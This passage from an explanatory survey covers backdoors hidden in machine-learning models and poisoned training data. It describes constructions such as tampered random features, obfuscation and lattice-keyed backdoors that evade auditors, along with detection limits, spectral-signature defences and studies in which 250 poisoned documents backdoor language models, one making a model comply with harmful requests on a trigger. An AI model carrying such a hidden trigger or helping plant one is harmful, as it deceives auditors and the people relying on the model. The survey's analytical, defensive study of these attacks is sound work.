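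Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, applied the idea to transformers. Even with full white-box access, a defender cannot trigger their backdoors, and so cannot find out before deployment what the model would do if triggered. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that this falls short of white-box undetectability. An auditor who can't trigger the backdoor may still be able to see that something is there.

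### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to networks in which most of the weights are random anyway. In the method known as *random Fourier features*, the trainer draws random vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$ and random offsets $b_1,\dots,b_m$ and never changes them. Training only sets the weights $w_i$ in

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\bigr)\right).$$

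An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, independently in every coordinate. Snoogle draws them from a slightly different distribution, in which a secret vector $k$ makes every product $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ nearly equal to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, and

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(t + \tfrac12)\bigr) = -\cos(2\pi t).$$

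Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision flips. This happens for any values of the $w_i$, so Snoogle can run the bank's chosen training method faithfully on the bank's own data.

An auditor who reads the weights would have to notice that the vectors $g_i$ line up in this way along one unknown direction. The proof that this is infeasible uses a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. Someone receives many pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector and $z$ lies between 0 and 1. Either $z$ is random, or it is

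$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1$$

for a secret vector $s$, a scale $\gamma$ and a small random error $e$. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the limit on the size of the change.) The task is to tell which. Without the error it would be easy, but with it, the remainder after division by 1 destroys nearly everything that standard statistical methods could use.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$ with a random $g_i$, and the network compares the units' combined output with a threshold. Snoogle draws the $g_i$ with slightly more variance along a secret direction $\nu$, so their covariance is $I + \theta\nu\nu^{\top}$ instead of $I$, where $\theta$ sets the amount of extra variance.

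Suppose an input $x$ has almost no component along $\nu$, and Snoogle adds $\lambda\nu$ to it. Across the units, the variance of $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ rises from $\|x\|^2$ to

$$\|x\|^2 + \lambda^2 + \theta\lambda^2.$$

An honestly trained network would not have the last term. The average output of a ReLU unit is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of its input, so the extra variance raises the total and, with suitable settings, pushes it past the threshold.

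To detect this backdoor, an auditor would have to find out whether the $g_i$ vary too much along some direction with only a few non-zero entries. This problem is *sparse PCA*, which is hard if planted clique is hard. With 10,000 inputs and 100 non-zero entries, there are more than $10^{241}$ sets of entries to consider. An auditor with unlimited time could check them all, but no known fast method works when the excess variance is small enough.

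The guarantee for ReLU networks is weaker than the one for Fourier features. Eggen and colleagues note that the auditor's advantage is only known to shrink to zero as the network grows, and may not be negligible in the cryptographic sense. It could shrink so slowly that an auditor would still have a useful advantage on a network of ordinary size.

In both constructions, the training data are clean and the training algorithm is the one the bank asked for. Publishing the random numbers doesn't help, because they are part of the weights, which the auditor can't distinguish from honestly generated ones. A procedure claim therefore also has to cover the source of the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply them itself, or that several parties could generate them jointly, so that they are random as long as one party is honest.

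These backdoors have a weakness that the signature version lacks, because activating one means adding the same secret vector to every input. Anyone who sees an application before and after Snoogle alters it can subtract one from the other to get the vector, so Snoogle's first customer could sell the same service to others.

### What a successful detector would have to break

A fast, reliable detector for the Fourier-feature backdoor could be used to solve continuous learning with errors and, through it, certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between any two points in the grid. Cryptographers believe that even a quantum computer cannot do this efficiently in high dimensions, and they have based much of the new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers on that belief.

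The link is unusually strong because even a detector that works only on typical models would yield a quantum algorithm for the hardest instances of the lattice problems. So an auditor can't hope that Snoogle's random draws will usually be easy. A detector for the ReLU backdoor would refute the planted clique conjecture, but less is at stake there because little practical cryptography depends on that conjecture.

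Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Their theorems support this conclusion for the architectures they cover. But the theorems apply in the limit of growing networks, so they don't rule out a detector that works on a network of one particular size. They also don't rule out a detector for other architectures.

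The results also limit solvers that prove robustness, since no efficient audit can be both sound and complete against an undetectable backdoor. Suppose a training method, used honestly, produced only classifiers whose decisions no small input change could flip, but someone could still plant such a backdoor. A sound solver could not certify the backdoored versions, so it would have to be slow or return "unknown" for many honest classifiers too, and an auditor could not infer from that result whether a classifier had a backdoor.

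### Scrambling the model

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs at a similar speed but nobody can understand its code. Kalavasis and colleagues used it to extend white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method. They assume that every honest trainer obfuscates a model before releasing it, through a process they call the "honest obfuscated pipeline". The trainer converts the network into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A company might have good reason to do this, since weights can reveal its methods and parts of its training data.

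They need a type of scrambling called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues had doubted that this was enough, because a backdoored circuit and a clean one give different outputs on some inputs.

A proof can get round this in two steps. Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256.

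1. Add a check to the clean circuit that overrides the decision whenever $G$, applied to certain bits of the input, gives $r$, a random 256-bit string. $G$ has at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs, so the chance that $r$ is one of them is at most $2^{-128}$. Almost certainly the check never succeeds, the outputs are the same as before, and the scrambled circuits are indistinguishable.
2. Replace $r$ with $G(s)$ for a secret $s$. Anyone who noticed the change could tell the generator's output from random bits. But now an input containing $s$ passes the check, so the backdoor works.

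Each of the two steps is undetectable, so their combination is too. Kalavasis and colleagues also added digital signatures to make the backdoor non-replicable, unlike the white-box backdoors of 2022.

They also define undetectable backdoors for language models. Text has no low-order bits in which to hide a key, so their construction uses steganography to hide it in the wording of the prompt. They have to assume that a suitable steganographic method exists.

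Kalavasis and colleagues achieve this generality with constructions they describe as purely theoretical. Nobody knows how to do this kind of obfuscation with a practical amount of computation, even for programs far smaller than a modern network. Their theorem also makes a backdoored scrambled model look like an honest scrambled model, and no supplier ships either. If Snoogle delivered a network made of billions of scrambled logic gates, the bank would have good reason to refuse it without looking for a backdoor.

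### Hiding from an auditor with unlimited time

The backdoors described so far are hidden only from auditors with limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) shows that, for one class of networks, a backdoor can also be hidden from auditors with unlimited computing power. It proves that an honest model and a backdoored one can be close in total variation distance, even when the auditor sees every weight. This part of the result needs no unproved assumption.

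They place three constraints on the network:

1. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by a matrix $A$ of random Gaussian numbers. The result is a shorter list of $m$ numbers, and training never changes $A$.
2. The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by too much. If $g$ is the function they compute, then for some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $$\alpha\|u - v\| \le \|g(u) - g(v)\| \le \beta\|u - v\|.$$ The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is called the distortion.
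3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each has some justification. Engineers have long used random matrices to reduce the size of data, because these matrices shorten each input while approximately preserving the distances between inputs. Limiting how far a network can stretch those distances makes it more robust. Computers already store data with limited precision.

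The backdoor is a secret list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, for which $Az$ is almost exactly zero. Adding $z$ to an input changes every entry, but

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers and the output hardly moves. An honest trainer draws $A$ at random. Snoogle draws $z$ first and then draws $A$ at random from the matrices that nearly cancel it. Everything else about the training is the same.

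The two ways of drawing $A$ give similar results because honest matrices nearly cancel many such lists too. In an honest matrix, each of the $m$ entries of $Az$ is typically of size $\sqrt n$. The chance that one of them is below $\kappa\sqrt n$, for a small $\kappa$, is about $0.8\kappa$. There are $2^n$ possible lists, so the expected number that the matrix nearly cancels is

$$2^n \,(0.8\,\kappa)^m,$$

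which is at least 1 as long as $\kappa$ is no smaller than about $1.25 \times 2^{-n/m}$.

Compared with honest drawing, Snoogle's method favours matrices that cancel many lists, and one that cancels twice as many as another is twice as likely to come up. If every matrix cancelled the same number, the two methods would give the same distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and that the total variation distance between the two distributions is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

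For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $m = 100$, ignoring that factor and any constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}} = 0.01.$$

An auditor who receives one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, can guess which it is with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{0.01}{2}$, or 50.5%, even with unlimited computing power. The logarithmic factor would roughly triple the distance of 0.01 and raise this limit to about 51.5%.

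A distance of 0.01 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and a simple test achieves an advantage of this order. The auditor adds up the squares of the entries of $A$. For an honest matrix of this size, the sum averages 100,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 14,100. For Snoogle's matrix, the sum averages 100 less, because Snoogle has removed nearly all the randomness in the direction of $z$. With one model, this test gives the right answer about 50.1% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. If the auditor could average the sums over 80,000 models from Snoogle, each backdoored separately, the gap would be two standard deviations of that average.

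### How much the key is worth

Honest matrices also cancel such lists, so almost every honest model of the same kind has colliding inputs like those in a backdoored model. Snoogle's advantage is that only it knows a list $z$ that produces them.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the value of this knowledge by the *backdoor strength*. It compares the closest pair of outputs that an efficient outsider can produce from two different inputs with the widest gap that the holder of $z$ ever gets:

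$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest gap an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest gap with the key}}.$$

A strength above 1 means that the key is worth having. They prove that it is at least of order

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\cdot\,\text{distortion}},$$

again apart from smaller factors. This half of the theorem does need an assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on learning with errors, a lattice problem closely related to the continuous version used in 2022.

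For the same $n$ and $m$, the bound is about $10^{3006}$ divided by the distortion. The distortion grows with depth, but ten standard layers would raise it only to about $10^{20}$ if their weight matrices added none. Without the key, the best known efficient method finds lists of $+1$s and $-1$s that reduce the entries of $Az$ from about 1,000 to about 10, ignoring constants. Lists that reduce them to about $10^{-3007}$ almost certainly exist, but nobody knows how to find one.

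No real model could have a strength like that. For a million terms to cancel so precisely, each entry of $A$ would need about 10,000 binary digits, and ordinary software stores 32 or fewer per number. After rounding, someone with the key might still produce much closer outputs than an outsider could, but the theorem's figure wouldn't measure the difference.

An auditor with the weights cannot truthfully certify that a model has no colliding inputs, because even honest models have them. Certifying that nobody planted any would require telling honest models from backdoored ones, which is nearly impossible. Auditors faced the same problem with the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

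Snoogle, however, can easily prove that it has a key by announcing $z$. Anyone can then run the model on $z$ and on a list of zeros and see that the outputs nearly match. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest company could use this to prove that it trained a model, and they describe how to make the proof reusable without revealing $z$. The bank has no similar way to check that its supplier has no key.

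### What the key can't do

This backdoor gives less control than the one in the loan example. It makes the model give nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + z$, where $z$ is a particular pattern. A dishonest customer couldn't use it to turn a refusal into an approval, but could at most change every field of an approved application and keep the approval. In an image, someone could add a pattern that people would notice but that barely changes the model's output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could hide stronger forms of control this way.

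The constraint on distortion also excludes most classifiers. A network that sorts images into ten categories ends with ten numbers, so some later layer usually has to compress its input, which sends distinct inputs to the same output. The demonstration therefore used an *embedding* model, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The model was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of clothing. A simple classifier applied to these lists was right about 89% of the time, against at most about 84% for purely linear models, so the network could still learn something useful under the constraints. When a picture of an ankle boot was altered using the key, the model placed it much closer to the original than to another boot.

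The theorem gives little assurance about this particular model. Its first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57. Under that bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, an auditor with unlimited computing power could guess right up to 79% of the time. The bound on the strength is below 1 even before any distortion. The demonstration shows that the key works in a trained network, but it is unknown whether an auditor could detect it there, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for such cases to future work.

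Their other experiments also lie outside the theorem. They planted keys in single layers with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs, then ran three search algorithms that weren't given the key. The planted key reduced the length of $Az$ to a few ten-billionths, while the best result without it was between 0.03 and 0.13. But cancellation this precise is so rare in honest matrices of that size that an auditor with unlimited time could recognise the planted ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think it is plausible that efficient auditors still couldn't recognise them, and all the rows of one planted matrix passed a standard test for Gaussian numbers. This is weak evidence, because a different efficient test might still detect the planting.

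They also report a problem with one of the 2022 constructions, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, who had worked on the undetectable watermarks, pointed out to them. The Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength below 1, meaning that an efficient outsider without the key can make better adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that the classifier gets wrong) than Snoogle can with it. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do, of order $d^{\varepsilon}$ instead of $\sqrt d$ for inputs with $d$ entries. For a million entries and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 4 against 1,000. But they were comparing the backdoor with the adversarial examples that exist in any classifier for general geometric reasons, and this family of classifiers evidently has closer ones that are easy to find.

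The undetectability theorem remains true, but it is much less alarming. If anyone can fool the classifier at least as well as Snoogle can, the weakness is in the classifier itself, and the bank would have received it from an honest supplier too. The finding concerns only the Fourier-feature construction. With the signature backdoor, only someone with the private key can flip a decision, provided the original classifier is robust.

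### Two attempts on ordinary image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 study networks closer to those people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter only the last few layers of an already trained image classifier. They add a faint signal along secret sparse directions and cover it with random noise. The signal carries the trigger's effect to the chosen category. They prove that, under the sparse PCA assumption, no efficient algorithm with all the weights can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added.

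Nobody knows the probability distribution of honestly trained weights, so Choudhary and colleagues had to construct an honest model for the comparison, which they did by adding noise to the original classifier. They argue that this choice is fair because, if the original classifier is confident enough in its answers, the noise never changes them, so the noisy classifier is as clean as the original. A sound detector, in their sense, must therefore accept the noisy classifier, and so must also accept the backdoored one.

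Eggen and colleagues raise the serious objection that training wouldn't naturally produce the noisy classifier. An auditor could reject every classifier with unexplained noise in its last layers. This would also reject harmless noisy models, but the bank would lose nothing, because honest suppliers have no reason to make them. The theorem rules out a detector that correctly judges every model by its behaviour, but the bank only needs one that works on the models it is likely to be offered. If Snoogle started from a public model, the auditor could also compare the two sets of weights and see that somebody had changed them, though not why.

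The measured accuracy raises another doubt. On the best-known of the three image collections, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the architecture, but accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. If the noisy reference models answer exactly as the original does, they lose no accuracy, so anyone who knew the original's score could spot an eight-point loss. The theorem concerns the limit of very wide layers, so it isn't contradicted, but the loss suggests that networks of the tested size are some way from that limit. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which corresponds to being right 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

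Eggen and colleagues do without the artificial reference model but give up the proof. They reason that a network that has learned to tell two categories apart must represent the difference between them as a direction in its activations. They find such a direction with a simple classifier, strengthen the network's response along it, and compute a change to the input that pushes an image across the boundary. The backdoored network differs from the clean one only in the weights of its output layer. To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish two distributions of weights that nobody can write down, which Eggen and colleagues conjecture is infeasible in practice.

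The conjecture may be right, but there is much less evidence for it than for the hardness of a lattice problem that cryptographers have attacked for decades. Not knowing the distribution makes it harder to prove that detection is impossible, as well as making the auditor's task harder. Eggen and colleagues also state that all trained networks contain directions that can serve as backdoors. Their experiments cover two architectures, so the claim about all networks depends on the general argument about telling categories apart.

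If they are right, their result resembles that of Bogdanov and colleagues in that the weakness is already present in honest models. But unlike Bogdanov and colleagues, they don't prove that outsiders can't find the key. The direction comes from the difference between two categories of images, so an outsider with the weights and similar images might also be able to compute it.

### Conditions a buyer could set

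No theorem yet shows either that a backdoor can hide in the weights of a language model or image classifier trained in the usual way, or that an auditor could find one. Goldwasser and colleagues note that practitioners usually start from random weights and then adjust all of them, but leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive this training. The results do rule out a fast method that finds every backdoor in every kind of network.

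The bank can also use the theorems to decide what to refuse. It can reject scrambled networks, parts that look like signature checks, and noise that nobody can explain. It can also reject frozen random layers, or insist that the random numbers come from a public recipe that Snoogle had no part in choosing.

The public recipe would be very effective against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. Snoogle gets its key by choosing $z$ before $A$. If the recipe fixes $A$, Snoogle has to find $z$ afterwards, as any outsider would. That search is infeasible under the same assumption that makes the key valuable, so the colliding inputs would still exist but nobody would know them.

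All of these methods require control over the weights or the random numbers, and the broker who sells the bank its loan records controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data would leave statistical traces in the model, so a broker probably couldn't achieve white-box undetectability. But the bank might want to examine the records before training on them.

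## Can an auditor tell a poisoned training set from a clean one?

Suppose the broker sells the bank a million loan records and has poisoned about 250 of them. The bank trains its own classifier, so nobody has tampered with the weights or the random numbers, and the auditor can read every record in the file. This audit is easier than auditing Snoogle's model in one respect, because the broker has less use for cryptography than Snoogle does. But the auditor doesn't know what the poison looks like, and this alone defeats any test meant to catch every kind of poison.

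### Four auditors and a coin toss

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turn the problem into a guessing game. Clean records come from a distribution $P_0$ and poisoned ones from another, $P_b$. A fair coin decides which kind of file the auditor gets. On heads, all $N$ records come from $P_0$. On tails, each record comes from $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise from $P_0$, so it has the distribution

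$$P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1-\gamma)P_0.$$

The auditor has to work out how the coin landed. Blind guessing is wrong half the time, so a test with an error rate of 1/2 is worthless.

They compare four auditors, each of whom has more to go on than the one before:

1. The auditor has the trained model and some fresh clean records.
2. The auditor has the training file itself and some fresh clean records.
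3. The auditor has the training file and knows $P_0$ exactly.
4. The auditor has the training file and knows both $P_0$ and $P_b$.

Anyone with the file can train the model, and anyone who knows $P_0$ can generate clean records. So if an auditor who knows $P_0$ exactly cannot solve a problem, neither can one who has only clean samples, however many, and a real bank has clean samples at best.

### Poison from a secret list

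The impossibility theorem concerns the auditor who knows $P_0$ but not $P_b$. It assumes that the two distributions have a total variation distance of at least $1-\beta$. When $\beta$ is small they hardly overlap, which one might expect to make the auditor's job easy. But if there are infinitely many possible records, then for any test there is some choice of $P_0$ and $P_b$ on which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible records is finite, say $|\mathcal X|$, then a test with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ in every case needs a file of size

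$$N \ge \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + \bigl(\beta|\mathcal X| - 1\bigr)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

The proof uses a simple kind of poison. Suppose clean records are equally likely to be any of the $|\mathcal X|$ possibilities. The broker picks a fraction $\beta$ of them at random, keeps the list secret, and draws his poison only from that list. The distance between the distributions is then at least $1-\beta$, as the theorem requires. Yet every record on the list is as ordinary as any record off it. The only clue is repetition, since draws from a shorter list produce duplicates sooner. If the list has $M$ entries, the auditor's error rate is at least

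$$\tfrac12 \exp\left(-\frac{N^2}{M-N}\right),$$

which stays close to 1/2 until $N$ is roughly as large as $\sqrt M$. The fraction $\gamma$ doesn't appear, so the auditor can fail even when every record in the file is poison.

Pichler and colleagues work out the required file size for several well-known datasets, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$. The closest to loan records is Adult, a collection of census records that researchers use to predict income. Multiplying the number of options in each field gives about $10^{21.86}$ possible records. The terms outside the product under the root are negligible, so

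$$N \ge \sqrt{0.001 \times 10^{21.86} \times \ln 5} \approx \sqrt{7.2\times10^{18} \times 1.61} \approx 3.4 \times 10^9,$$

in agreement with the $10^9$ in their table. Adult has fewer than 50,000 records. At that size the error rate in the worst case is at least 0.4999999998. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the same formula asks for more than $10^{116}$ images.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for real data. They treat every combination of fields as equally likely, but people's age, education and occupation go together. If only a trillion combinations ever occurred, the minimum for Adult would fall to about 40,000 records. (Meeting the minimum doesn't mean that a working test exists.)

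The theorem also covers poison that does no harm, because it requires only that the poison be different. If a file has no duplicates, neither the auditor nor a training algorithm can infer from some records on the secret list which others are on it. The classifier would therefore treat new records from the list like any others, and the broker would have no working trigger.

In a second example from the same paper, the poison is harmful. The data are 150 points in a plane, each with one of two labels. The detector projects the points onto one line and checks that the results follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the line flips the labels of about half the points and moves them so that their projections keep the same distribution. This shifts the boundary that a classifier learns, but the detector still raises no alarm (its p-value is 0.24). An auditor who had also checked the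 direction at right angles to the line would have noticed the poison at once, because the poisoned points are on average about seven standard deviations from where they should be in that direction.

The attacker evades detection here because he knows the test before he chooses the poison. Pichler and colleagues conclude that designing detectors that assume nothing about the attacker is futile, though they accept that detection can work in specific settings.

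Detection is also possible when there are few enough kinds of record to count. The auditor compares how often each kind occurs with how often $P_0$ predicts it, and raises an alarm if the total variation distance between the two is at least $\gamma(1-\beta)/2$. This achieves an error rate of $\alpha$ whenever

$$\alpha > 2|\mathcal X| \exp\left(-\frac{2N\gamma^2(1-\beta)^2}{|\mathcal X|^2}\right).$$

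With ten kinds of record and a tenth of the file poisoned, about 26,500 records are enough for an error rate of 10%. With 250 poisoned records per million, the formula gives more than four billion. A better test might need fewer. The bank could reduce its records to ten kinds, such as five age bands with two decisions each, but the poisoned records might then look the same as the clean ones.

### If the auditor knew the poison

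For the auditor who knows both distributions, the best strategy is to compare how probable the whole file is under each. The resulting error rate is

$$\frac12 - \frac12\,\mathrm{TV}\left(P_0^N, P_1^N\right) \;\ge\; \frac12 - \frac{\gamma N}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b),$$

where $P_0^N$ and $P_1^N$ are the distributions of whole files. The lower bound on the right matters only if there is very little poison or if it is almost identical to clean data. With 250 poisoned records that look nothing like clean ones, $\gamma N$ is 250 and the distance is 1, so the bound is $\tfrac12 - 125 = -124.5$. No error rate can be negative, so the bound rules out nothing. In fact this auditor goes wrong only when the coin lands tails and, by chance, no poison gets into the file at all, which has a probability of about $10^{-109}$.

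The broker can't avoid this by making the poison more like clean data, if he wants the backdoor to work. Suppose that training on a poisoned file produces a working backdoor 95% of the time, and that training on a clean file produces the same weakness by accident 5% of the time. Someone who knows the trigger can test a file by training a classifier on it and trying the trigger. The distance between the two kinds of file is therefore at least 0.90, and the best test is wrong at most 5% of the time. So someone who knows the trigger can detect any poison that works reliably.

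### Cats in hats

An auditor who knew exactly what honest data look like would still need to be able to say which of their patterns count as backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct, and pictures of cats in hats are unusual but possible. Models trained on these data tended to label any picture with an added hat as a cat.

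Clean data can also produce triggers, such as the word "tomatoes" in film reviews. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph makes ordinary ImageNet classifiers more likely to label the photograph "tennis ball". A method that flags every picture containing a strong cue would also flag legitimate pictures of tennis balls, and deleting them would make the classifier worse at recognising tennis balls.

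Every defence therefore depends on some assumption, stated or not, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort the existing defences by what they assume. Some assume that the trigger is small, but the hats are not. Others assume that poison never helps the model on clean inputs, but correctly labelled poison can. Still others assume that every important natural feature appears in more examples than the attacker can alter. Training separate models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote depends on this last assumption, but real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples.

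### Spectral signatures

The best-known assumption is that the model's activations will distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. A network that has learned to respond to a trigger must represent the trigger somewhere in its activations, so examples containing it might stand out there even if they look normal to a person. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) calls this trace a spectral signature.

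To look for poisoned examples, the auditor trains a model on the suspect file and records the model's internal representation of each example as a list of numbers. For each label, the auditor subtracts the average list from each example's list and finds the direction in which the results vary most. The auditor then removes the examples furthest from the average along that direction and retrains the model. In the 2018 experiments, this often removed all the poison and brought the error rate on triggered inputs to within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data.

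A short calculation shows when it should work. Let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples with some label be poisoned, and let their average representation be a distance $d$ from the clean average. If each group has variance $\sigma^2$ along the line between the two averages, the variance of both groups together is

$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2.$$

The extra term equals the natural variance when $d$ is about $4.6\sigma$ if 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about $63\sigma$ if 250 in a million are. At smaller distances, the direction of greatest variation may well be a harmless one, such as the difference between business and private borrowers.

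An attacker can also try to keep $d$ small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images that the model represents much like the clean images in the same category. The researchers ran the method only on the poisoned category, where 100 of the roughly 800 images were poisoned, and had it flag 135. For most pairs of categories it found none of the poisoned images, and in its best case it found almost half. Flagging 135 images at random would have caught more than a dozen.

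### Assuming the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder for an attacker to violate, because it depends on the attack being successful. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. They define the feature's strength as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the improvement from one more example. If a backdoor works with $p$ poisoned examples and not with none, $g$ must rise somewhere between 0 and $p$, so the trigger must be strong somewhere in that range. The assumption is that at a chosen point in the range, the trigger is stronger than every other feature found in the same number of examples. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the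 latter.

To measure strength without knowing the features in advance, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and estimated how much each training image improves or worsens the model's performance on every other image. Each poisoned image greatly improves performance on the other poisoned images, so they look for a group of images that have this effect on one another. They prove that the group with the highest score is exactly the poisoned set if the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough. Finding this group is NP-hard in general, much like finding a planted clique, so they use a quick search that may miss it.

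The tests covered eight attacks, which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the images. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger after each method cleaned the data. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method, assumes that poisoned images don't help the model on clean ones.

| Method | Four attacks that changed labels | Four attacks that kept labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 11–50% | 42–76% |
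| Spectral signatures | 13–78% | 72–86% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 85–86% | 71–86% |
| Strongest feature | 83–85% | 84–85% |

The new method was the most consistent, though it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of the eight tests but clearly worse in the other two.

The assumption failed in one case, when the attacker poisoned 5% of the images. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, which was more than the backdoor needed, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed the problem by training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead. But they noticed it because they knew which images were poisoned, which an auditor wouldn't, and could see that the method ranked them badly.

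The method also does not determine whether a file contains any poison. In most of the tests, it removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, and it would do the same to a clean file. Removing them may be a sensible precaution, but the bank would learn nothing about the broker from it. The bank would also have to train its classifier many times, which is feasible for a small loan model but not for a large language model.

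### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to measure poison by percentage, which made large language models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant.

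The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest were also trained on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each dataset. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. The backdoor was deliberately harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

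The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of its training text.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

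An auditor therefore can't count on a larger dataset to dilute the poison. The largest model's training data contained about 260 million documents, if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. The auditor would have to read about 3.1 million of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. At one document a minute, this would take 26 working years. Someone who knew the trigger phrase could find all 250 with a text search.

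Anthropic limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". It is still uncertain how well such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. After the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use later stages to teach the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive these later stages. In a smaller experiment, where a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

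Two later studies differ on whether backdoors survive clean training, but they planted them at different stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data. Altering 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach refusal (2%) was enough for the trigger to work over 90% of the time, but a later stage of clean training on pairs of better and worse answers deactivated the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned the pretraining data instead. With one of two poison designs, the backdoor survived three later stages of clean training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On ordinary requests for shell commands, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in 0.0% of samples, so testing on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

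That second study poisoned 0.1% of the data, over 600 times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data in the 2025 study, so it doesn't show that the effect of 250 documents would survive the same treatment.

### Whatever poison can teach, an auditor can learn

The broker's keyed pattern in 20 digits of each record failed because the training algorithm couldn't learn it. Any trigger he plants through examples has to be one the algorithm can learn from them.

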